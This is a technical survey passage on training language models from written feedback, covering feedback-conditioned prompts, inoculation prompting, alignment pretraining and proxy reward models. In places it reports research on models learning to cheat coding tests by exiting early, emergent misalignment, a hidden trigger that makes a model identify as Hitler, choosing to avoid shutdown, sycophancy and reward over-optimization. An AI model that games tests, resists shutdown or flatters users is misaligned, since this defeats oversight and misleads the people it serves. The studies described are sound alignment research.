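When the feedback pool in the online stage included praise for conciseness, short answers received more of it and training made the next answers even shorter, until the loss became unstable. The researchers had to filter out favourable comments about length. Praise for cheerfulness could similarly make answers more and more cheerful.

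Luo and colleagues also hope that a model can combine comments that appeared separately in its training data, much as an image generator trained on pictures of bananas and of surfers can draw a surfing banana. A model trained on "cheerful but vague" and "accurate but glum" might respond well to "cheerful and accurate". The posterior formula doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only comments that occur in the data.

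### Asking for bad feedback

Luo and colleagues tested whether the policy follows the comment in its prompt by trying four comments on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Comment in the prompt | Accuracy | Answers containing code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely positive | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Entirely negative | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |
| Correct, but verbose and "could be streamlined" | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
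| Correct, but "slightly verbose with superfluous code" | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |

The same trained model scored 68.5% or 17.1% depending on the comment. The original model scored 63.8%, so training on bad answers had not made the good ones worse. The training also taught the model to vary its answers with the comment. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which was told to expect the same comments but did not have this training, scored between 76.2% and 77.5% whatever the comment said.

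Asking for either of the two extreme comments works much like saying "be happier" or "be sadder", but the model also reproduces whatever else the answers that received that comment had in common. Asking for the entirely negative comment more than doubled both the share of answers with code and the average length, though the comment mentioned neither. If a model's happy answers tend to leave out bad news, asking for "that was happy" will produce answers that are happier but also leave out more bad news.

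### How "be happier" can make answers sadder

The comments so far have mostly been descriptions or verdicts. Commands are different because people usually say "be happier" when an answer was not happy. The analysis below is original to this reference, and its numbers are invented.

Return to the model whose answers are 30% sad. A reader says "be happier" after 90% of the sad answers and 10% of the happy ones, so out of 100 answers, the command follows 27 sad ones and 7 happy ones. Bayes' rule gives

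$$P(\text{sad} \mid \text{"be happier"}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 0.79$$

A model that fits these examples perfectly writes sad answers 79% of the time when its prompt contains "be happier". It writes happy answers 95% of the time when the prompt contains "That was happy", as calculated earlier. The training procedure is the same in both cases, but "be happier" describes what the answer lacked instead of what it contained.

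An online stage that used "be happier" as its target would further raise the share of sad answers, to 97% after one round. Putting "be sadder" in the prompt also has the opposite of the intended effect. If the reader says "be sadder" after 90% of the happy answers and 10% of the sad ones, a model prompted with it gives happy answers 95% of the time.

The model's earlier training has the opposite effect. An instruction-tuned model treats "be happier" as a request, so before this training it might give sad answers only 5% of the time after those words. As in context distillation, the gradient is the model's probability minus the target, here 0.05 − 0.79 = −0.74. This pushes the model strongly towards sad answers, and the push fades only as the model approaches 79%. If the trainer stops when the rate has reached 30%, the command will seem to have no effect.

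What the model learns depends on the amount of training, any penalty on divergence and the variety of the comments. The model can learn which answers the exact words "be happier" follow if they occur thousands of times, but the ordinary meaning of the words probably keeps more influence if every reader phrases the request differently. Even then, the model could learn a general rule that a request in this position follows an answer that lacks what was requested.

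The third comment in the MATH500 test provides weak evidence of this reversal. A person who reads that a solution "could be streamlined" would shorten it, but the policy's answers were longer than after the entirely positive comment (722 compared with 605). The comment also called the solution verbose, so the policy may have followed that description and ignored the suggestion.

### Wording and relabelling that keep the direction

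Collecting descriptions instead of commands is one way to avoid the reversal. Luo and colleagues instructed GPT-5-nano to write its summary comments with adjectives and adverbs and not to mention where the answer could improve. ALT's labels, such as "nontoxic", are also descriptions. Real users will still type commands, but a language model could rewrite "be happier" as "that was not happy" before training, and the user could ask for "that was happy" afterwards. Marking the comment as expected feedback also helps keep the model from taking it for a request.

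A trainer who wants to keep using commands can replace each one with a command that the answer did follow. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this for reasoning problems in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*. When the model failed after "Generate a correct answer to this problem", they changed "correct" to "wrong" and trained the model to give the failed answer in response to the new instruction. They also added a loss that lowered the probability of each answer under the instructions paired with other answers. For tone, the trainer would put "be sad" before the sad answers and "be happy" before the happy ones. The commands then keep their ordinary meaning, and "be happy" works as a command at test time.

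Across 12 reasoning tasks, the model trained with relabelling averaged 67.7%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained only on correct answers and 34.7% for the one trained with PPO. More than half of its lead over the model trained only on correct answers came from two tasks about tracking objects as people swap them. The base model, FLAN-T5-large, is very small by current standards.

Relabelling is harder when the feedback doesn't come in fixed pairs of opposites. *AgentHER* (2026) has a language model read the record of what an AI agent achieved and write a new request that the attempt fully satisfies. A second model, from another developer, then rejects any request that the record doesn't clearly support. A similar check would catch a merely polite answer that the first model had mislabelled as an answer to "be happy".

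The other remedy is to change which answer the model learns to write. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that feedback-conditional policies treat feedback as a goal, so the model tries to write an answer that would receive it. The paper's own method treats feedback as information about an earlier attempt. "Be happier" makes sense as information about a gloomy first answer, and the reversal arises only when the feedback becomes the goal. Song and colleagues also put the first answer and the critique before the second answer, so "be happier" still asks for a happier answer.

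*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts a bad answer and a good one in the same training text, as in "A bad answer is…, a good answer is…". Each label describes the answer after it, so its meaning isn't reversed, and the model can compare the two answers. Human judges preferred summaries from this method to summaries from training on one labelled answer at a time, by 42.3% to 29.6%, with the rest ties. Using varied phrases instead of just "Good" and "Bad" helped only a little, and judges called 74% of those comparisons ties.

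ALT and the feedback-conditional policy both train on the answer that received the comment, so "be happier" would lead the model to produce another answer like the one the reader complained about. But Tayal and colleagues describe this family of methods, including these two, as training on a prompt, a critique of a first answer and the revised answer. With that data, "be happier" would lead to a happier answer.

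## Putting the command itself into the training text

All the methods so far train the model on answers. Training it on the words "be happier" instead would only make it more likely to write that sentence, so it might tell users to be happier in the same flat tone as before.

The trainer can use the command in two better ways. One is to turn it into a description, such as "This assistant always answers cheerfully", and train the model to predict text that contains the description. The other is to put the command in the prompt and train the model on answers that obey it. Surprisingly, a model trained the second way often shows less of the requested behaviour once the command is removed.

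### Acting on a description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model would act on a description without seeing any examples of the behaviour. They invented seven chatbots with different habits, such as Pangolin, which answers in German, and Albatross, which answers incorrectly. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 copies of a one-sentence description of each chatbot. The test prompts then gave a chatbot's name and a question but didn't mention its habit. The model behaved correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring.

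Replacing the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised the score to 17%. The researchers also added descriptions of three other chatbots, along with examples of their answers, so that the model could learn that descriptions predict behaviour. These examples had no effect without the paraphrases. It is not clear why paraphrasing helps so much. One possible reason is that a model can memorize one repeated sentence as a string of words, whereas 300 paraphrases share only their meaning.

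Larger models did better, mainly at acting on the descriptions, while even the smallest could recite what a chatbot did. A model may therefore say it is cheerful when asked but still write flat answers. The task was also harder when the model had to combine two facts, that a company called Latent makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When the prompts mentioned only the company's assistant, the best score across the seven chatbots was 9%.

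A weak tendency can still matter if later training rewards it. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write film reviews as Pangolin. A review earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 points for being in German, though the prompt didn't mention German. After 500 updates, a model that had been trained on the descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time. A model trained on the same texts without those descriptions never learned to earn the larger reward. Descriptions of a cheerful assistant might similarly produce the first few cheerful answers that reinforcement learning needs.

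### Descriptions by the million

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of AI systems to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of them, about 1% of the text was synthetic articles, stories and papers about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. They then gave each model questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

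| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect than those about misaligned AI, and the effect carried over to questions that no document covered. It also lasted through further training as a chat assistant. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But after the same chat training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. A description that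 makes a model sadder at first could therefore make it happier after further training.

These documents were more like worked examples than a sentence like "the assistant is cheerful". Each question they covered had about 2,800 documents of each kind, which described an AI taking one action and explained why it rejected the other. The questions also tested which option a model picks, and that may be easier to change than how it writes.

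In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked at how much such training depends on examples. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and chat training, they trained models on documents about AI systems that assign ships to trade routes, either to maximize profit or to follow a charter of seven rules. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a GLM-4.5-Air model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and one trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time.

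This result was fragile. When 164 of the 8,192 assignments favoured the opposite motive, the first figure fell to 13% and the second to 46%. In conversation, the charter model endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned models on assignments that demonstrated only five of the seven rules. Midtraining on the charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that demonstrated these two rules with the same amount of general description. A 4-billion-parameter model showed no effect from midtraining at any amount they tried.

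Descriptions of a cheerful assistant would have the same problem. Most answers in ordinary chat training have a neutral tone, and each neutral answer to a question that deserved a cheerful one contradicts the descriptions. Tice and colleagues may have seen lasting effects partly because their chat training contradicted the documents less. The safety examples in that training were mostly about misuse, whereas the documents were about deception and power-seeking.

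### Requesting the trait during training

The second way is to put the command in the prompt and compute the loss only on the answer. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) used this to keep a model from picking up an unwanted habit. The researchers rewrote solutions to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model learned both habits and showed them on unrelated requests too. The researchers then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" as the system prompt and removed that sentence for testing. This model almost never used Spanish, but it often wrote in capitals. When they asked for capitals in the training prompt instead, the model wrote in Spanish but not in capitals.

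Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The earlier example of the word "dreary" shows how this could work. The model gives "dreary" a probability of 0.9 with "always be sad" in its prompt and 0.2 without it. Suppose 90% of the training answers use the word. Without the instruction in the training prompt, the gradient on the word's log-odds starts at 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, the same push towards sadness as in context distillation. With the instruction, the gradient starts at 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the model has nothing to learn about this word.

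*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the effect as a subtraction between rewards. Let $q$ be the distribution of the training answers and $z$ the instruction. Leaving out a constant factor, the reward that remains for an answer is

$$\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid z, x)} = \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid z, x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The first term on the right is what training would reward without the instruction. The second is how much the instruction already raises the answer's probability. If sad answers are four times as common in the training data as in the model's usual output, and the instruction also makes them four times as likely, the two terms cancel.

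Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, give a rough formula for the size of the effect. Let $T_0$ be the level of a trait before training, $T_z$ its level with the instruction in the prompt, and $T^*$ its level in the training answers. After training with the instruction and then removing it, the level is

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_z)$$

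where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. The formula assumes that training runs until the model matches the answers.

As a made-up example, suppose a model scores 20 out of 100 for sadness normally and 60 with "be sadder" in its prompt, and that $k$ is 0.8.

| Sadness of the training answers | After training without the instruction | After training with it, then removing it |
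|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 28 |
| 60 | 60 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 12 |

In the last row, the trainer asked for sadness and trained on answers much sadder than the model's usual ones, but the model became less sad. With the instruction in its prompt, the model was already sadder than the training answers, so training on them made it less sad. Most of that change remained after the trainer removed the instruction.

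Wichers and colleagues tested the formula on tone. They trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief, with "Write a brief response" in the training prompts. When prompted without that instruction, the trained model was almost as playful as one trained normally but showed almost none of the added brevity. In one case, as in the last row of the table, a trait fell below its original level. Across eight traits, including optimism and enthusiasm, $k$ was usually close to 1.

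A second test shows why it may be hard to remove one mood and keep another. The training answers were both empathetic and playful, and the prompts asked for playfulness. The model didn't become more playful, but it didn't learn empathy either. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the instruction had already made both traits likely. An instruction to be sad could similarly keep a model from learning tenderness.

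In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on answers that praised users for correct mathematics. When the training text included instructions to praise the user, the trained model praised users less but still agreed with their wrong solutions. Instructions that brought out more of a behaviour before training generally suppressed it more afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. The exact wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

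### What inoculation leaves behind

The simplest alternative explanation is that the model learns to behave differently whenever the training prompt is present, regardless of the prompt's content. Removing any fixed prompt would then weaken everything the model had learned. This probably explains part of the effect, since GPT-4.1 also learned capitals less well when the prompt requested Spanish.

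But the meaning of the prompt matters too. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly elsewhere. A prompt describing the insecure code prevented most of this effect, while a similar prompt that didn't mention the flaw did little. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that prompts requesting the trait worked better than placebo prompts. Strong requests for the trait reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models, two of which had been trained on documents about aligned AI.

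The model can learn what a command means beforehand. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model to associate the prompt "You are Bob" with speaking Spanish. Putting that sentence in the training text then kept the model from learning to speak Spanish in general, almost as well as a direct request for Spanish did. Associating "Alice" with capital letters worked less well.

Inoculation doesn't erase the trait. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that led it to identify as Hitler when a question used a certain format. Without inoculation, it did so 31% of the time. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most runs when no system prompt was present, but putting the prompt back raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters",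 brought the behaviour back in many cases. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

A model trained on sad answers with "be sadder" in the prompt might therefore become very sad when a user writes "don't be sad". In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), suppressed behaviour returned more often when a prompt put the model into an internal state similar to the one produced by the training prompt. This similarity predicted the return better than similarity of wording or meaning, which suggests that wording alone may not show which prompts will bring a behaviour back. The evidence is only correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

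Training on the model's own answers reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written itself under the inoculation prompt. When later given the same prompt with other questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. This fits the explanation based on surprise, because the model's own prompted answers are already likely under that prompt.

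Another remedy is to show the model how to respond when nobody requests the unwanted trait. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took the 5% of training examples that had the wanted trait without the unwanted one and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. They gave these examples varied prompts that didn't request the unwanted trait, and kept the inoculation prompt on the rest. In all six of their tests, including one meant to suppress a poetic style, the unwanted trait appeared less often than with ordinary inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait. A trainer whose example answers are mostly tender but gloomy could do the same with the few that are tender without being gloomy.

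Suppressing a trait also doesn't teach its opposite. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim, which requires giving the right answer as well as not agreeing. Inoculating against sadness could likewise leave a model neutral, so a trainer who wants a happy model would still need to train it on happy answers.

### One message in two positions

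Jose and Stastny (2026) compared documents and prompts directly in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B with reinforcement learning on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, for example by exiting before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned on other tasks. A system prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented this misalignment, though the model still cheated.

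Jose and Stastny then put a similar message into about 56,000 synthetic documents and trained the model on them before the reinforcement learning, leaving the message out of the prompt. The model described cheating favourably, even when challenged, but became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. When documents linked cheating to particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat also expressed those views. They conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the one between cheating and bad character.

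The effect of "be sadder" on a model's ordinary tone therefore depends on where the trainer puts it.

| Position of the words in training | Likely effect when the prompt doesn't contain them |
|---|---|
| The model predicts the bare command | Little or no change in tone |
| The model predicts many varied descriptions of a sad assistant | Sadder, unless later training contradicts them |
| The command helps to produce sad answers, but the trainer removes it before training on them | Sadder |
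| The command stays in the prompt while the model trains on sad answers | Slightly sadder, unchanged or less sad |

If a trainer fine-tunes a model on saved conversations in which users typed "be sadder" and the model complied, the model mostly learns to do what it already does on request. To change the model's default tone, the trainer has to delete the request from the prompt and keep the sad answer. The model then learns to be sad with people who never asked for it, so the trainer should first check that the user wanted a lasting change.

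## Converting comments into rewards

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for every answer the model writes, but people comment in words, and usually on only a few answers. A trainer can use these comments to build a scorer that grades every answer during training. The comments affect the model only through these scores, so the result depends on how well the scorer measures what the commenter meant by "happier".

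### Sentiment and written principles

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, tried an early version of this in a game. One player steered a robot that collected coloured shapes, while another, who could see what each shape was worth, sent chat messages. A program then had to learn the values from the messages. It measured the sentiment $\zeta$ of each message and worked out which features the message was about. "Good job" referred to the shapes the robot had just collected, for instance, and "I think Yellow is bad" to yellow ones. Linear regression then estimated a weight for each feature:

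$$\zeta \approx f \cdot w$$

Here $f$ marks the features the message refers to, and $w$ holds their estimated values. Playing with human teachers, the program earned 34.7% of the highest possible score. A version that also inferred what teachers left unsaid, for example by treating the words "pink circles" alone as praise, earned 42.8%. Human learners, who could also see their own scores, earned 44.3%.

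The same regression could learn that a reader dislikes gloomy endings, but it could get commands backwards. "Be sadder" refers to sadness, and a program that scores sentiment would probably rate it as negative. The regression would then give sadness a negative weight, and training would make the model's output less sad.

A language model can usually tell a request for sadness from a complaint about sadness, so it can judge answers directly. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a model two answers to a prompt and asked which was better according to a written principle. The model's choices became training labels for a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The researchers used 16 principles and 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons for harmlessness, and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness. They expected the method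 to work for writing style, tone and personality too. A trainer could use "choose the happier answer" as the principle, and "choose the sadder answer" for the control.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) found that a preference model trained on principles about particular unwanted traits discouraged those traits slightly better than one trained only to favour what is "best for humanity". A narrow principle about happiness might likewise control tone better than a broad one, but it would not discourage inaccurate answers.

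### A score for each phrase

A preference model gives one score to a whole answer. *TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead converts a critique into separate scores for the phrases it discusses.

Suppose the traveller with the delayed flight gets a shorter answer: "Eat something and stretch your legs. The lounges are full." A reader comments, "Useful ideas, but the ending is gloomy."

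GPT-4o first links each part of the comment to the answer. It has to quote exact phrases from the answer and label each one good or poor, including a phrase only if the comment supports its label. Here it might list "stretch your legs" as good and "The lounges are full" as poor. If there is no human comment, GPT-4o reasons about the answer and writes a critique before choosing phrases.

Each token in a good phrase then gets +1, each token in a poor phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0. If each word is one token, the words in "Eat something and" get 0 each, the next three words get +1 each, and the last four get −1 each.

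Wang and colleagues grade answers during reinforcement learning with a smaller model instead of GPT-4o. They fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to take a prompt and an answer and produce the critique and the two lists of phrases. If its training data contains enough comments like the one above, this reward model can write "the ending is gloomy" about new answers and quote the words responsible.

The policy then writes new answers, the reward model comments on them, and the resulting scores $\delta_t$ weight the gradient:

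$$\sum_t \delta_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Wang and colleagues call this a natural-language gradient, but the comment only determines which tokens become more likely and which less likely. Training does not differentiate through the comment itself.

Taken literally, the formula makes "stretch your legs" more likely, "The lounges are full" less likely, and has no direct effect on the opening words. But the researchers train with PPO, which also gives each token some credit or blame for what follows, because an early word can lead to a bad ending. In a simplified version without the KL penalty or PPO's estimate of future scores, the advantage of token $t$ is

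$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\, \delta_k$$

The constant $\gamma\lambda$ is typically about 0.95, so a score counts 5% less for each token further back. The table compares this with giving the answer's total score, $3 - 4 = -1$, only at the last word.

| Word | Its own score | Advantage with phrase scores | Advantage with one final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
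| stretch | +1 | −0.33 | −0.74 |
| legs | +1 | −2.52 | −0.81 |
| The | −1 | −3.71 | −0.86 |
| full | −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Training with one final score discourages every word by a similar amount, whereas training with phrase scores mostly discourages words near the start of the gloomy sentence. It also discourages "legs" to a lesser extent, despite the praise, because four penalties follow.

PPO's estimate of future scores can correct this. If the model usually ends such answers gloomily, the estimate already includes those penalties when the model reaches "legs", so they barely lower that word's advantage. A cheerful ending would score above the estimate and get a large positive advantage.

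Wang and colleagues calculate that a score 20 tokens before the end carries about 2.8 times as much weight as it would in a single final score, since $0.95^{-20} \approx 2.8$. They describe the feedback as nearly three times more effective for early tokens, but the calculation compares weights in a formula and doesn't measure how fast a model learns.

The comment also doesn't supply a better ending. Training lowers the probability of "The lounges are full", and other continuations become more likely, whether or not they are cheerful. The language model has to generate something like "Then watch the planes take off" on its own before the reward model can reward it. In this respect, phrase scores use less of the comment than ILF, whose reviser writes the happier ending.

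A lack of cheerfulness is harder to score than gloom because there may be no words to quote. In one of the paper's examples with a similar problem, the critique is that a summary leaves out someone's worry about having a manuscript rejected, and GPT-4o marks "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor. GPT-4o's instructions allow it to mark a phrase this way when the phrase takes up space that more important content could use. If a user says "be happier" about a flat but useful answer, the same approach could penalize good advice for not being cheerful.

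### Testing the phrase scores

Wang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models to summarize Reddit posts from Scheurer and colleagues' dataset, write Python programs and answer open-ended questions. In the table, PPO uses one reward per answer. "No reasoning" means GPT-4o listed the phrases without first reasoning and writing a critique.

| Test | DPO | PPO | ILF | Text2Grad, no reasoning | Text2Grad |
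|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.224 | 0.262 | 0.259 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Programs (average of four tests, % correct) | 61.0 | 62.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (following instructions) | 32.6 | 32.4 | 30.1 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (reasoning) | 81.0 | 82.7 | 80.9 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.01 | 7.43 | 7.08 | 7.49 | 7.58 |

Text2Grad scored highest on every test. It also beat PPO and DPO with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and each training step took only 9–11% longer than with PPO.

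Some of the lead over PPO could come from GPT-4o's judgement, since PPO's rewards came from preference data or, for programs, from unit tests. When human feedback replaced GPT-4o's on the summaries, the score was 0.286, compared with 0.291 for the full method and 0.262 for PPO. So, at least for summaries, most of the gain over PPO doesn't depend on GPT-4o writing the critiques.

The choice of phrases matters a great deal. Without the reasoning step, the model trained on programs did worse than the original model, which scored 61.1%. Scoring individual tokens throughout a summary, instead of only the chosen phrases, gave nonzero scores to about 70% of the tokens, many of them function words. It lowered ROUGE-L to 0.196, about the same as supervised fine-tuning alone (0.195). Giving more weight to the nouns and verbs in each phrase, or to its earlier tokens, did worse than weighting all its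 tokens equally.

Tone would probably be among the harder things to score. When the reward model marked a token as poor, GPT-4o's label agreed 84% of the time for programs but only 46% of the time for open-ended questions. On those questions, the reward model also found just 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor. Human reviewers still approved 82% of the annotations for those questions, perhaps because more than one phrase can reasonably count as the weak point. None of the tests measured tone, so we don't know how well the method would handle a comment like "the ending is gloomy".

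Phrase labels can also work without a reward model. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses human labels on parts of coding agents' work in a preference loss. The loss uses the same kind of log-ratio as DPO, but computes it separately for each labelled span. Training raises it for spans labelled positive and lowers it for those labelled negative. The method avoids the reward model's mistakes, but can train only on work that people have labelled. (Self-distillation can also provide token-level signals without a reward model.)

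### Updating the scorer with new comments

A reward model that learned from comments on a language model's original answers may become unreliable as training changes those answers. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) therefore collect new comments during training. The language model trains against a proxy reward model, which stands in for an expert whose time is scarce. The expert then comments on some of the latest answers, the researchers use the comments to update the proxy, and training continues.

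They tested this on two tasks, with a stronger model acting as the expert in each. Claude Opus 4.1 judged Qwen3-8B's 1,000-word stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for AI safety experiments. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each answer and scored it from 0 to 100. The proxy started as a copy of the model being trained.

As an upper reference point, Ye and Benton trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 graded answers. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of this gain each cheaper method achieved:

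$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{J - J_0}{J_{\max} - J_0}$$

Here $J$ is the expert's average score for the trained model, $J_0$ is the score before training, and $J_{\max}$ is the score after training directly on the expert's scores. Recovering 35% of the gap raises the average score by about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans.

One way to update the proxy is to change its prompt. The expert compares its own assessments of ten answers with the proxy's, then writes a grading rubric. The researchers generate several rubrics this way and keep the three whose grades best match the expert's on a larger set of answers. They train for 50 steps, then have the expert grade 100 new answers. If the average score has fallen by more than one standard deviation since the last check, the proxy is over-optimized, meaning that training against it now makes the answers worse by the expert's standards,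 so they stop training and generate new rubrics. They check regularly because they found over-optimization hard to reverse.

The other way is to fine-tune the proxy on the expert's critiques and scores. Proxies updated this way were more robust, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for over-optimization.

| Method | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: saving in expert samples | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: saving in expert samples |
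|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | 8% | not reported | 39% | not reported |
| Updated rubrics | up to 35% | about 50-fold | about 35% | about 30-fold |
| Fine-tuned proxy, less data | about 80% | up to 20-fold | 100% | 10-fold |
| Fine-tuned proxy, more data | 100% | 3-fold | 100% | not reported |

Rubrics helped with stories, but most of the gain came before the second update. They didn't help with plans, where the original proxy did at least as well. Putting examples of the expert's grading in the proxy's prompt mostly didn't help, although using separate examples for each story topic closed about 35% of the gap. Using the comments to improve the writing model's prompt, without updating its weights, closed none of the gap for stories and 25% for plans.

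Even the less demanding methods need many comments. The smallest fine-tuning runs on stories began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 in each round. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators took about three minutes per comment. At that speed, one person would need about 150 hours to write the first 3,000 critiques, and probably more, because a full story takes longer to read than the short summaries those annotators commented on.

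The written feedback mattered more than the scores. A proxy that learned only from the written feedback recovered about 80% of the gap for stories, the same as one that also received the expert's scores. A proxy trained only on the scores became over-optimized within 200 steps in every round, even with the larger amount of data. But that proxy predicted a number directly, whereas the others wrote out their reasoning first, so some of the difference may come from the reasoning rather than the information in the comments.

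It also mattered when the comments were collected. Ye and Benton trained new copies of the original model with proxies from different rounds of the story experiment. Proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but one based only on comments about the original model's stories did not. A happiness scorer would similarly need comments on answers from a model that has already become happier.

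### When a useful score becomes harmful

An approximation from Ye and Benton helps explain why training against a proxy can improve answers at first and then make them worse. A small update changes the probability of an answer roughly in proportion to its advantage under the proxy:

$$\Delta \pi(y \mid x) \approx \eta\, \pi(y \mid x)\, A_{\mathrm{proxy}}(x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. Multiplying each change by the expert's score and adding up the results gives the expected change in that score:

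$$\Delta J_{\mathrm{expert}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[A_{\mathrm{proxy}}(x, y)\, R_{\mathrm{expert}}(x, y)\big]$$

Training should therefore help as long as the proxy tends to give higher scores to the answers the expert prefers. Suppose a model gives flat, warm and gushing answers equally often. A happiness scorer gives them 2, 6 and 8 points, while a reader gives them 2, 8 and 6. The average in the formula is about +4.9, because both score the flat answers much lower than the others. Once training has removed the flat answers, the scorer and the reader rank the remaining two kinds in opposite order, so the average becomes −1 and further training makes the answers worse for the reader.

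In this example, the same scorer is comparing different answers. In the experiments, the agreement between the proxy and the expert also declined during training. However, the approximation is too optimistic and often predicted an improvement while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suspect that sudden failures, such as incoherent or extremely long answers, are one reason. In one story run, the expert's scores dropped sharply when the stories became much longer and began switching languages.

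The paper acknowledges that a language model is a simplified substitute for a human expert, and that the experiments covered only two tasks with one or two runs per method. A KL penalty might have slowed the decline, but the experiments didn't use one.

### Weddings, reassurance and goblins

*Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that researchers at OpenAI accidentally over-optimized a GPT model for positive sentiment, after which its continuations of stories always ended up at a wedding party. The transition was usually plausible, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. The account is second-hand, from Paul Christiano, and the researchers tested only fiction prompts.

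The scorer probably scored weddings higher than other happy events. If it also scored each story separately, another wedding would score as high as the first. The model would look very successful by its average happiness score, even though its stories had become nearly useless to anyone who wanted a different ending.

When Bai and colleagues trained models too long on rewards based on written principles, some answers became too harsh and others had a forced warmth. The models began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. In one answer to a racist question, the model rejected the premise, then assured the user of their worth and offered to listen.

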